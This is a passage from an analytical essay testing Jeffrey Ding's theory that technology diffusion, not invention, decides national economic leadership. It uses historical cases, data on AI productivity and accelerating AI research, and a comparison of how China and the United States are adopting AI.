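By the 1990s, however, American companies dominated the most profitable parts of the computer industry, with Microsoft supplying the operating system for most personal computers and Intel the processor. Ding's thesis discusses this as "Wintelism", from Windows and Intel. A leading-sector theorist could argue that the United States stayed ahead by dominating the right part of the industry, while Japan had won the wrong part, memory chips and video recorders. Ding can reply that American productivity depended on how millions of firms used computers, including firms that had no role in making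 them. Still, the United States led in both invention and use by the end of the period, so the 1990s are less decisive evidence than the 1980s about which mattered more.

Kang's simpler explanation is that Japan was too small. He puts the 1990s populations at 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States, which means Japan would have needed almost three times the American income per person to match the American economy. His American figure is too high. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so Ding's description of Japan as about half the size is more accurate. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was still real, because in the first half of the 1990s its income per person peaked at around 85 percent of America's and its total output at 71 percent.

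The 85 percent and 71 percent figures can't come from the same kind of measurement, because a country with half the population and 85 percent of the income per person has about 43 percent of the total output. The 71 percent probably reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s, which raised Japanese prices in dollar terms. So Kang is right that Japan was unlikely to have the larger economy, even if all had gone well.

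However, population can't explain why Japanese productivity growth almost stopped, since Japan had roughly as many people in 1995 as in 1985. Kang attributes the slowdown to what he broadly calls culture: politicians avoided reform, the public was fairly comfortable, and the country turned inward. He notes that the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from about 46,500 in 2000 to about 14,000 in 2023. He calculates that Japan's economy would have been nearly $5 trillion larger by 2019 if it had grown by 3 percent a year after 1990.

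Ding's published reply addresses population but not this argument. The argument deserves an answer, because a country that resists reform will probably be slow to reorganise its offices around computers and also slow to grow for other reasons. Economists usually also give a large role to the collapse of Japan's property and share prices around 1990, after which banks kept lending to companies that should have failed. Such companies have little reason to invest in new systems, so poor adoption of computers could be partly a result of Japan's economic troubles.

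### The Soviet Union, 1950 to 1970

The Soviet Union, Ding's example of a diffusion deficit, spent heavily on research, trained many scientists and had a space programme that made it look like a close rival to the United States. But in 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency concluded, in a passage that Ding quotes for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, that the average technology in use was behind that of the United States and Western Europe in every major branch of industry.

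Part of the reason was that planners gave factory managers bonuses for meeting output targets, and stopping a production line to install better equipment put those bonuses at risk. Managers also had no competitors who could take their customers if they kept their old machines. The country had enough engineers, so this is another case in which skills alone did not make technology spread.

The CIA's assessment also partly answers Drezner's complaint about hindsight, because intelligence analysts saw the weakness of Soviet diffusion while it was happening. They looked at what ordinary factories used, and did not need to know which technology would later prove most important.

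The Soviet case is a weaker test of the two theories than the other cases, though. The Soviet Union did not sell satellites to the world, and its computers and consumer goods were poor, so a leading-sector theorist would not have expected it to grow rich either. The case does show that large research budgets and spectacular inventions can be very misleading guides to the state of an economy. It also shows that a country can lack good diffusion and still remain a military superpower for decades, as the Soviet Union did, if it concentrates on weapons.

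Seow opens his review with a Russian story that fits the Soviet case well, though he doesn't apply it to the Soviet Union. In Nikolai Leskov's "The Left-Handed Craftsman", the Tsar brings home an English clockwork flea, and Russian smiths prove their skill by fitting tiny horseshoes to its feet, but the flea can no longer dance. One of the smiths later learns abroad that Russian soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust, and he dies before anyone passes on the warning. Seow thinks Ding should pay more attention to how people maintain, modify and use technology once it has arrived.

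### Evidence from larger samples

Studies of many places can help show whether the four cases are unusual. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, traced the spread of about 25 technologies over two centuries. They used the curve of each technology's use over time to separate adoption lag from intensity of use. A late start shifts a country's curve to the right, while low intensity keeps it lower even after many years.

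They found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner after their invention than they once did, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people use them is wider than it was for earlier technologies. Differences in how soon technologies arrived explain a good part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, while differences in how much people used them explain it in the twentieth.

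This supports Ding's emphasis on intensity, with two reservations. People in poor countries use fewer telephones and cars partly because they are poor, so low intensity is a result of low income as well as a possible cause. Also, the widest differences in intensity are between rich countries and very poor ones. The difference between two great powers is usually much smaller and may matter less to which of them is ahead.

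*Engineering Growth* (William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo, 2022) compares skills with invention more directly. It counts engineers and patents in American counties during the second industrial revolution and compares both with incomes today. Counties with one standard deviation more engineers in 1880, a substantial but not extraordinary difference, have incomes about 16 percent higher now. The figure for patents is about 10 percent.

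To check that rich counties weren't simply attracting engineers, they used differences in engineering that came from the land-grant colleges, which the federal government began to support in 1862, and did not depend on local wealth. This partly answers the worry that schools follow industry. But 10 percent for patents is not trivial, and some of the engineers were inventors themselves. Counties also share a currency, a legal system and an army, and workers can move freely between them. A successful county may gain at its neighbours' expense in a way that is weak evidence about rival nations.

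In the sixth chapter of his book, Ding uses a statistical test on a broad sample of countries and finds that those with stronger skill infrastructure in software engineering also use computers more widely. Wei and Solingen value this as a check on whether the theory applies outside the great powers. But the test covers only part of the argument, since it does not show that countries that use more computers grow faster than their rivals. Rich, well-governed countries also tend to have both more software engineers and more computers, which may explain some of the correlation.

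### How far the cases reach

Four cases are few for a general law about nations, and these four are not independent, because the United States comes out ahead in three of them. It spread technology better than Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union did, but it also had a huge domestic market, abundant resources, many immigrants and no war on its own soil after 1865. Any of these could have helped it to adopt technology and to grow. To separate the effect of diffusion from these advantages, one would want a country that had few of them and still rose to the top by spreading technology well. Britain is the only candidate among the four, but cotton and trade make the effect of diffusion hard to isolate there.

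Wei and Solingen add that not every country that excels at diffusion becomes a leading power, so diffusion is at most one of several requirements. They also ask whether diffusion sometimes results from geopolitical ambition instead of causing it, since governments preparing for war have reasons to modernise their industries.

The negative claim in premise 1 has better support than the positive one. German dyes, Japanese electronics and Soviet rockets all show that a country can be first in an important technology without becoming the most productive. Cotton is the only example that still gives leading-sector theory much support. The positive claim, that diffusion mainly decides which country leads, is plausible and fits much of the evidence, including the American gains in services that Ding does not emphasise. His narrower claim that engineering education explains which countries diffuse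 technology best is more doubtful.

None of the cases resembles a halt at the frontier, because in all of them the technology kept improving while it spread. It is hard to say how much the spread depended on the improvements. American businesses in the 1990s bought computers that were far cheaper and more powerful than those of 1980, and later connected them to the internet. If computing had stopped improving in 1980, the American advantage in adopting it might have been much smaller, either because many of the most valuable uses would never have become practical or because Japan would have had time to catch up in the uses that remained.

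Britain's effort to keep its machines at home was the nearest thing to an attempt at lock-in. Parliament banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and reproduced the spinning machines there largely from memory. The bans were meant to stop foreigners from copying existing machines, and they left British inventors free to build better ones. A frontier freeze would instead stop the development of better technology while letting everyone keep using what already exists.

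## Whether AI spreads and pays off like earlier general-purpose technologies

Premise 2 is that AI is a general-purpose technology, but the argument about a freeze also depends on how quickly AI pays off. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to pay off, which gave countries that adopted them widely time to overtake the countries that invented them. AI could be a general-purpose technology and still pay off so quickly, or speed up its own development so much, that no country gets this chance.

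### The three criteria

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI appears to meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology: continuing to improve, being widely used and leading to further inventions.

Continuing improvement is the easiest to show. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for similar performance by about two-thirds each year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability and found that three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the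 answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

AI has also prompted further inventions. Companies have built coding assistants and search tools on top of language models and designed new chips to run these models. Biologists use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in their research.

Wide use is harder to judge. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is high and growing, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Ding requires only that a technology could be useful in most sectors, which is easier to meet than Carollo and colleagues' requirement that it has already spread. His criterion is also better for testing his theory, because if a technology counted as general-purpose only after it had spread, a failure to spread could never be evidence against the theory. The case for AI is strong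 by Ding's standard, since the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a customer's complaint.

Brainard (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy* that AI has the hallmarks of a general-purpose technology and could lift productivity growth for a decade or more, though she thinks diffusion is at an early stage. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, is more cautious in *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), where it expects useful but not revolutionary effects over the next decade.

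Martin Baily and colleagues, whose work the Federal Reserve paper draws on, compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, but its effect on growth faded once everyone had one. The dynamo kept improving and prompted other inventions for decades. The microscope made research more productive. Ding's theory assumes AI will be like the dynamo, while most serious objections to premise 2 amount to the claim that it will be like the microscope, but with a much larger effect on research.

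### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will spread and pay off as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They agree that AI methods are improving fast but expect the economic effects to take decades, because invention, application and adoption are separate processes, each with its own obstacles.

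Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then apply it by building products, for example a program that summarises medical records. A hospital adopts the program when it buys it and changes how its staff work. A laboratory can often test a new method in weeks because it needs little besides computers and data, but a hospital needs longer to find out whether a program makes its patients safer.

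One of their examples is a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed about two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it caught were patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. The hospitals had adopted the program without getting much of the benefit.

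Reliability can matter more to the payoff than ability. Suppose an insurance clerk takes 60 minutes to settle a claim, and a model can draft a decision in one minute. If the clerk has to spend 40 minutes checking each draft, the company saves about a third of the clerk's time. If the model is reliable enough for the clerk to check only one draft in ten, the average falls to five minutes and the company saves more than 90 percent. The model may be only slightly better in the second case. But the company also needs a record of past decisions to know that the model is better, and a rule about who is responsible when a claim is wrongly refused.

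An insurer's data may cause as much trouble as its AI model. If the policy is in one computer system, the repair estimate is in another and the customer's last phone call was never recorded, the model can't settle the claim, however capable it is. Factory owners also had to reorganise to use electricity, and Rinehart (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that regulation held back their experiments until about the First World War.

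Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the most capable AI agents existed, and models have since improved faster than most forecasters expected. Their claim is about how long ordinary organisations take to make use of progress in methods, so these advances don't refute it. Large productivity gains across ordinary firms would be much better evidence against it.

### What AI has done to productivity so far

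Such gains have not clearly appeared. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, separates AI's effect on demand (the money people spend because of it) from its effect on supply (what workers can produce with it). In November 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated the demand effect using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. American spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, but it had raised gross domestic product (GDP) by an estimated 0.3 percent or so, because most of the equipment came from abroad. Including the stock market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

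Neither number measures what AI does for the firms that use it. Furman thinks a small productivity gain has begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Furman had been more specific in a July interview with a Chinese business outlet, reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). American labour productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and he guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point over the whole period. Since productivity rose by about 14 percent in that time, AI would account for less than 4 percent of the rise. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that the recent improvement in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

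Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity payoff has begun. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson thinks American productivity growth doubled in 2025 and the country is entering a "harvest phase". But Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that, by his calculation, the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which has fallen according to the 2026 figures.

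Brynjolfsson's phrase refers to the "productivity J-curve", which he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a major new technology first spends time and money on retraining staff and redesigning its work. The statistics include that time and money but mostly leave out what the firm is building, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Furman sees this in American firms. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no gains yet, most have hardly started, and perhaps 10 percent have found large gains.

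The J-curve is plausible, but it can also be used to excuse almost any disappointing figure, because one would expect low productivity now whether or not large gains are coming. The computer boom gives some reason for patience. In the review by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner recalls economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and adds that the gains appeared in the 1990s.

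The race to the frontier may also be slowing diffusion. Brainard argues that AI companies' demand for capital raises the cost of borrowing for everyone else. Furman's figures are consistent with this, showing that private investment outside data centres and their equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, and that spending on new factories fell by 22 percent in a year. The New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics (2026) adds that AI companies' spending has raised the prices of consumer electronics. If loans and equipment cost more, manufacturers that have to rebuild their plants to use AI well will find it harder to do so.

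The figures so far fit Ding's slow timetable better than hopes of an immediate boom. Furman forecasts that American productivity growth will rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. That would be roughly a return to the average from 1947 to 2007, which ITIF puts at 2.3 percent. But most of these data describe what firms did with models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't rule out much larger effects from newer models. The main reasons to expect such effects are the ways AI differs from electricity.

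### AI that does AI research

AI systems now do some of the work of designing AI, whereas electric motors only helped to build better motors. If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, the leading country could extend its lead without doing anything else well, and the slow spread of older models elsewhere might hardly matter.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the most detailed evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data and interviews with staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in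 which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thinks that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning, and METR says that much of that evidence allows several interpretations.

METR also tracks models' time horizons, a measure introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every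 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's older data to allow for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The most dramatic figures are for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen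 by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that AI research has become seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

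The broader indexes do not show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. So the loss figures are weaker evidence for self-accelerating research than the assessment of Anthropic, even though they look more impressive.

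Critics also doubt that success on METR's tasks carries over to research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The Epoch AI report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

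These findings are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. A laboratory can double its pace if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose which experiments to run. But a lead that grows without limit probably requires AI to choose the experiments too, and the evidence that it can do this is much weaker.

A different reply is that research will accelerate, but not necessarily in only one country. Chinese laboratories also use AI for research, and if their models are half a year behind, they may get the same help half a year later. A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent this. Kaplan says computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have dominated recent progress. If so, the American lead might well grow, but it would depend on chips as much as on AI improving itself.

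### Agents in place of engineers

In Ding's theory, a country needs a broad pool of engineers because somebody has to adapt a new technology to each firm's work. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, might do some of this. An agent could read a wholesaler's old stock-control program, connect it to a language model, test the connection and write instructions for the staff. Few small firms can afford an engineer for that. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that China faced an "implementation gap" in making language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses, and agents could narrow this kind of gap in any country.

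If this happens, better models will raise diffusion capacity, and inventing AI will be harder to separate from spreading it. In the review by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen similarly ask whether AI is a special case because its self-replication could become the main driver of its diffusion.

Nobody seems to have measured how well agents install AI in ordinary firms, but there is some evidence from programming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes controlled trials in which models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while later models appeared to speed them up. The trials probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. However, these developers were experts working on software they knew, while an agent installing AI at a wholesaler has to deal with undocumented practices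 and a warehouse manager who may oppose it.

The best reply to this argument is that engineering was never the only difficulty. Someone also has to decide which jobs to change, let the agent see confidential records and take the blame when it makes a mistake. Agents can plan a reorganisation, but they can't make a manager give up half of her department. The firms Furman describes already have access to very capable models and have hired people to work out how to use AI, but so far with little result.

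This reply is a stronger defence of diffusion as the deciding factor than of Ding's account of what causes diffusion. If agents make technical skill widely available, willingness to reorganise becomes the scarce resource, and the supply of engineers will explain less about which countries adopt AI well. Countries with weak skill infrastructure, if they could buy or download good agents, might also gain more from them than countries with plenty of engineers. In that case, being first to build the agents would give a country little lasting advantage in using them.

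### How fast people are adopting AI

In Ding's theory, a country that is better at adopting a technology has decades to overtake its rivals. The economist Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories around 1900 and only a little more than half in the early 1920s. Personal computers were in about 8 percent of American homes in 1984 and about half in 2000. Generative AI has spread much faster. CSIS reports that Microsoft calls it the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history, ahead of the internet and the smartphone.

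AI spreads quickly because most of what it needs is already in place. A household in 1900 had to get its home wired and then buy appliances, but an office worker today can start using a chatbot in a minute on a computer she already has. Software updates also reach users automatically, whereas a factory had to replace its old motor to get a better one.

Fast adoption would weaken the case for diffusion if every country soon used AI about as much as it could, because the better adopter would then be ahead for only a few years. The half-point difference in annual growth adds up to about 16 percent over thirty years but only about 2.5 percent over five. Rapid adoption could also make each year's gains larger, so a shorter lead would not necessarily mean a small advantage. The case for diffusion depends mainly on whether the slower country ends up using AI as heavily as the faster one.

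Counts of users are a poor measure of how intensively people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to an American survey from August 2024, in which about 40 percent of adults had used generative AI. The same research suggested that it assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are old, but Federal Reserve staff still found light use or none at most firms in 2026. AI may therefore have a very short adoption lag but a slow rise in intensity of use. If it follows the twentieth-century pattern that Comin and Mestieri found, in which intensity mattered more than lag, the country that is better at adopting AI could still gain an advantage.

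The comparison with electricity also slightly favors AI. Chatbots could spread in months because people had already spent decades buying computers and phones and building the internet. AI won't have that advantage in parts of the economy where it needs new equipment or buildings.

If critics are right that AI spreads quickly, though, frontier innovation becomes more important, because once every country has absorbed the current model, the only remaining advantage is having a newer one.

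### An office tool and an artificial researcher

Two hypothetical technologies show when diffusion decides national advantage and when invention does. In both cases, one of two equally sized countries invents the technology and has a six-month lead, while the other is better at spreading technology.

The first technology makes every office that uses it 10 percent more productive and never improves. If offices produce half of each country's output, the national gain is half of 10 percent, multiplied by the share of offices using the technology. After ten years, the inventor has spread it to 40 percent of its offices and gains 2 percent (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.40), while the rival has reached 80 percent and gains 4 percent. The inventor's six-month lead is worth very little, because even at the rival's faster pace only another 4 percent of offices adopt the technology in half a year, which adds 0.2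 percent to output.

So diffusion determines which country gains more, unless the inventor can charge a high price. If the rival paid a quarter of its gains to the inventor in fees, each country would end up 3 percent richer, and with any higher fee the inventor would gain more. This is the kind of profit leading-sector theorists have in mind. An AI developer would find it hard to collect when a free or cheap competitor is only a few months behind.

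The second technology replaces most researchers, including the ones who improve it. In this example, its first doubling in ability takes 12 months, the second takes six and the third takes three. The rival follows the same path six months later.

| Months from the start | Inventor's ability | Rival's ability | Inventor's ability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
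| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The rival is never more than six months behind, but as progress accelerates, a six-month lag means a growing gap in capability. The rival's ability to diffuse technology hardly helps, because a country can put an AI researcher to work in a few dozen laboratories without changing its offices and factories. Invention therefore determines which country has the advantage, at least while the acceleration continues. Real technologies eventually reach limits, and if the inventor reaches them first, the rival catches up.

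Even if AI makes scientific discoveries, they raise a country's output only when firms use them. A new drug has to go through trials, and a new alloy needs a foundry. A rival country can also copy many discoveries once they are public, and might then spread them faster than the country that made them. Military and cyber uses are different, because a few copies of the AI might be enough.

But the artificial researcher could also improve the office tool. Suppose the inventor's version raises productivity by 30 percent while the rival's still raises it by 10 percent. With only 40 percent of its offices using the tool, the inventor gains 6 percent, against the rival's 4 percent. A country that spreads AI half as widely as its rival needs a tool more than twice as good to come out ahead. American and Chinese models are about half a year apart, so a difference that large seems unlikely for routine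 office work, where an older model often does nearly as well, and more likely for jobs that the older model can't do at all.

In most firms, today's AI resembles the office tool, except that it keeps improving, and premise 2 describes it well. Inside the leading AI companies, it has begun to resemble the artificial researcher, and the premise is less certain there. If a freeze really stopped the training of better models, it would also interrupt the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and AI would become more like the dynamo that Ding's theory describes. The inventor would keep whatever lead the loop had produced by then, so the date of the freeze could matter a good deal.

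## How well China and the United States spread AI through their economies

Premise 3 is that China is better than the United States at spreading AI through its economy, or is becoming so. Jeffrey Ding, whose theory supports premise 1, measured diffusion capacity in both countries and found China weaker. Most of his evidence predates the chatbots and agents that offices now use. Whether premise 3 holds in offices, services, software and government depends on whether China's earlier weakness has carried over to AI.

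### Measuring diffusion capacity

Research spending and patents are poor measures of diffusion capacity because they reflect how much new technology a country tries to produce. A patent is counted once, no matter how many firms use the invention. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country, but one comparison across nine fields ranked it most successful at pioneering innovations and least successful at adopting them. Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute also cites a study in which research spending and patenting were less closely related to later productivity than efforts to spread information about new products and processes were.

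Counting the firms that use a technology is a more direct way to measure its spread, but the count also reflects what firms can afford. Ding therefore also looks at conditions that should help technology spread, such as a broad supply of engineers and close contact between universities and industry.

Ding's broadest comparison uses the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks about 130 economies on dozens of indicators. He sorted the relevant indicators by whether they reflect innovation capacity or diffusion capacity, then averaged each country's ranks.

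| Average rank in 2020 (lower is better) | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | about 48 | about 34 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15 |

China ranked only two places behind the United States on innovation but about 21 behind on diffusion. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, but the gap between its two rankings was less than half the size of China's.

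Part of China's gap between innovation and diffusion probably comes from the choice of indicators. As Ding explained to The Wire China, the innovation indicators include the research reputation of a country's top three universities and the average research spending of its top three firms. A country of 1.4 billion people can easily have three excellent universities, and its ordinary ones don't affect the score. The diffusion indicators depend more on typical conditions across the country, which are usually worse in a middle-income country than in a rich one. The exact size of the gap therefore doesn't mean much, but China's low diffusion rank still matters because Ding's theory is about ordinary firms.

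Figures on actual use show the same pattern. China came 83rd in the International Telecommunication Union's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Ding found that Chinese businesses lagged far behind American ones in using computers, industrial software and cloud computing, in which a firm rents computing power and storage over the internet. A firm that already keeps its records online can connect an AI model to them fairly easily, while one that keeps them on paper or on a single office computer has to move them first. CSIS still describes China's low cloud adoption as an obstacle to upgrading its software.

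Ding's figures on training are less convincing. He counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States for 2020 and 2021. He meant this as a low bar for whether a university could train average AI engineers, but it measures research. Yuan Wenkai, his own example of the kind of worker China needs, runs an automated warehouse for a logistics firm and graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong. A school like that would probably fail Ding's test, so his count may miss many of the places where China trains people to apply AI.

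China has since moved up the same index, to 11th overall in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024). It came third for knowledge and technology outputs but only 44th for institutions, which resembles the imbalance Ding described. Its rank of 11th for business sophistication, which includes links between universities and firms and the absorption of outside knowledge, fits his account less well. But WIPO's categories mix the indicators that Ding separated, so they can't show whether the deficit has shrunk.

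In early 2026, Ding still told the South China Morning Post that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would determine the winner, according to part of the interview reproduced in climateerinvest's blog post *China vs. USA* (2026). He had already discussed on Sinica how he might change his book's chapter on China in a second edition. If the contest takes decades, surveys from the first three or four years can show only which country started well, not which will win.

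### AI Plus and its targets

The Chinese government is trying to solve its diffusion problem with AI Plus, a programme that the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in August 2025. The programme aims for AI agents and "intelligent terminals" (phones, cars and other devices with AI built in) to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke points out that the policy document mentions neither AGI nor chips. He thinks this reflects the government's emphasis on adoption rather than indifference to either.

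Ministries and local governments turn the general aims into plans for particular industries and places. *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (闫, 2026) describes an industry ministry plan to bring AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028. The plan also calls for 100 model applications of agent software in key industries, which other firms could presumably copy.

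The government has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies try out AI applications before others adopt them. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan for industrial software, with 20 demonstration projects planned. The problems it aims to address include software that is hard to use and reflects a weak understanding of industry. The idea is to solve a problem once and turn the solution into a standard, so that the next firm spends less. Ding thinks engineering disciplines do something similar by carrying lessons from one workplace to others.

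China's official figures on the spread of AI look impressive. According to Xinhua, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80 percent. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) relays another figure from the agency, originally from the market research firm IDC, that AI penetration in Chinese industry rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in one year.

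Neither figure comes with a definition of penetration, and the definition can change the result greatly. Suppose a country has 100 insurers, each with 20 kinds of task, and 80 of the insurers use AI for one kind of task each. Penetration is 80 percent if one counts firms and 4 percent if one counts tasks. Hardly any industry can reorganise most of its work in a year, so a fivefold rise probably reflects many first trials or a change in how IDC counted. The new figure of 80 percent also does not show that China has met its 2027 target early, because the target concerns agents and devices and the figure concerns industries.

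In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan sees both a bearish and a bullish case for AI Plus. Ding's views on Chinese policy support parts of each. He told The Wire China that leaving more decisions to provinces and cities helps a general-purpose technology spread, because people close to the work can see where it is useful. But he worried that the central government was becoming more active in choosing technologies. He said a central plan for AI written three years before the interview might have concentrated on computer vision, while one written at the time would have been almost entirely about language models. AI Plus gives local governments room to experiment, but it gives their officials a reason to report high AI penetration whether or not anyone is working differently.

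### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys that cover both countries avoid some of the problems with official Chinese figures, but they contradict one another. CSIS compares three of them. In July 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, but that American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. Both results can be true because an organisation counts as a user even if only one department is trying out a chatbot.

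The consulting firm McKinsey found almost no difference in regular AI use in March 2025, with 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. According to CSIS, Chinese respondents were more likely to use AI regularly for work (25 to 15 percent), while North Americans were more likely to use it both at work and privately (42 to 31 percent). Each region's two figures add up exactly to its total, so the first group must use AI only for work, and the total shares using it at work were nearly equal. McKinsey's regions are larger than the two countries, and people who answer a consulting firm's questions aren't typical workers.

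Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 31.3 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 16.4 percent of Chinese people in that age group. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the American figure rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter.

Microsoft estimates how many people use AI from computer usage data rather than surveys. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it starts with data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share them, and calculates the share of these users who visit sites such as ChatGPT. It multiplies that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. Then it adds an estimate for phones, assuming that the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the internet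 in general, and subtracts people it has probably counted twice.

For example, if 20 percent of Windows users in a country visit AI sites and half the population has a computer, Microsoft estimates that 10 percent of the population uses AI on a computer. If phones carry as much internet traffic as computers, it adds another 10 percent for phones. It then subtracts 1 percent (10 percent of 10 percent) for people who use AI on both, which leaves 19 percent.

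This method works badly for a country where people mainly use AI through phone apps. If someone in Chengdu talks to ByteDance's assistant Doubao on her phone every day but never uses a computer, the estimate accounts for her only through what Windows users do. Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China are partly limited. They also blend a country's figure with the world average where few users agree to share data. China's figure for the second half of 2025 was 16.3 percent, the same as the world's, which may be a coincidence or a result of the blending.

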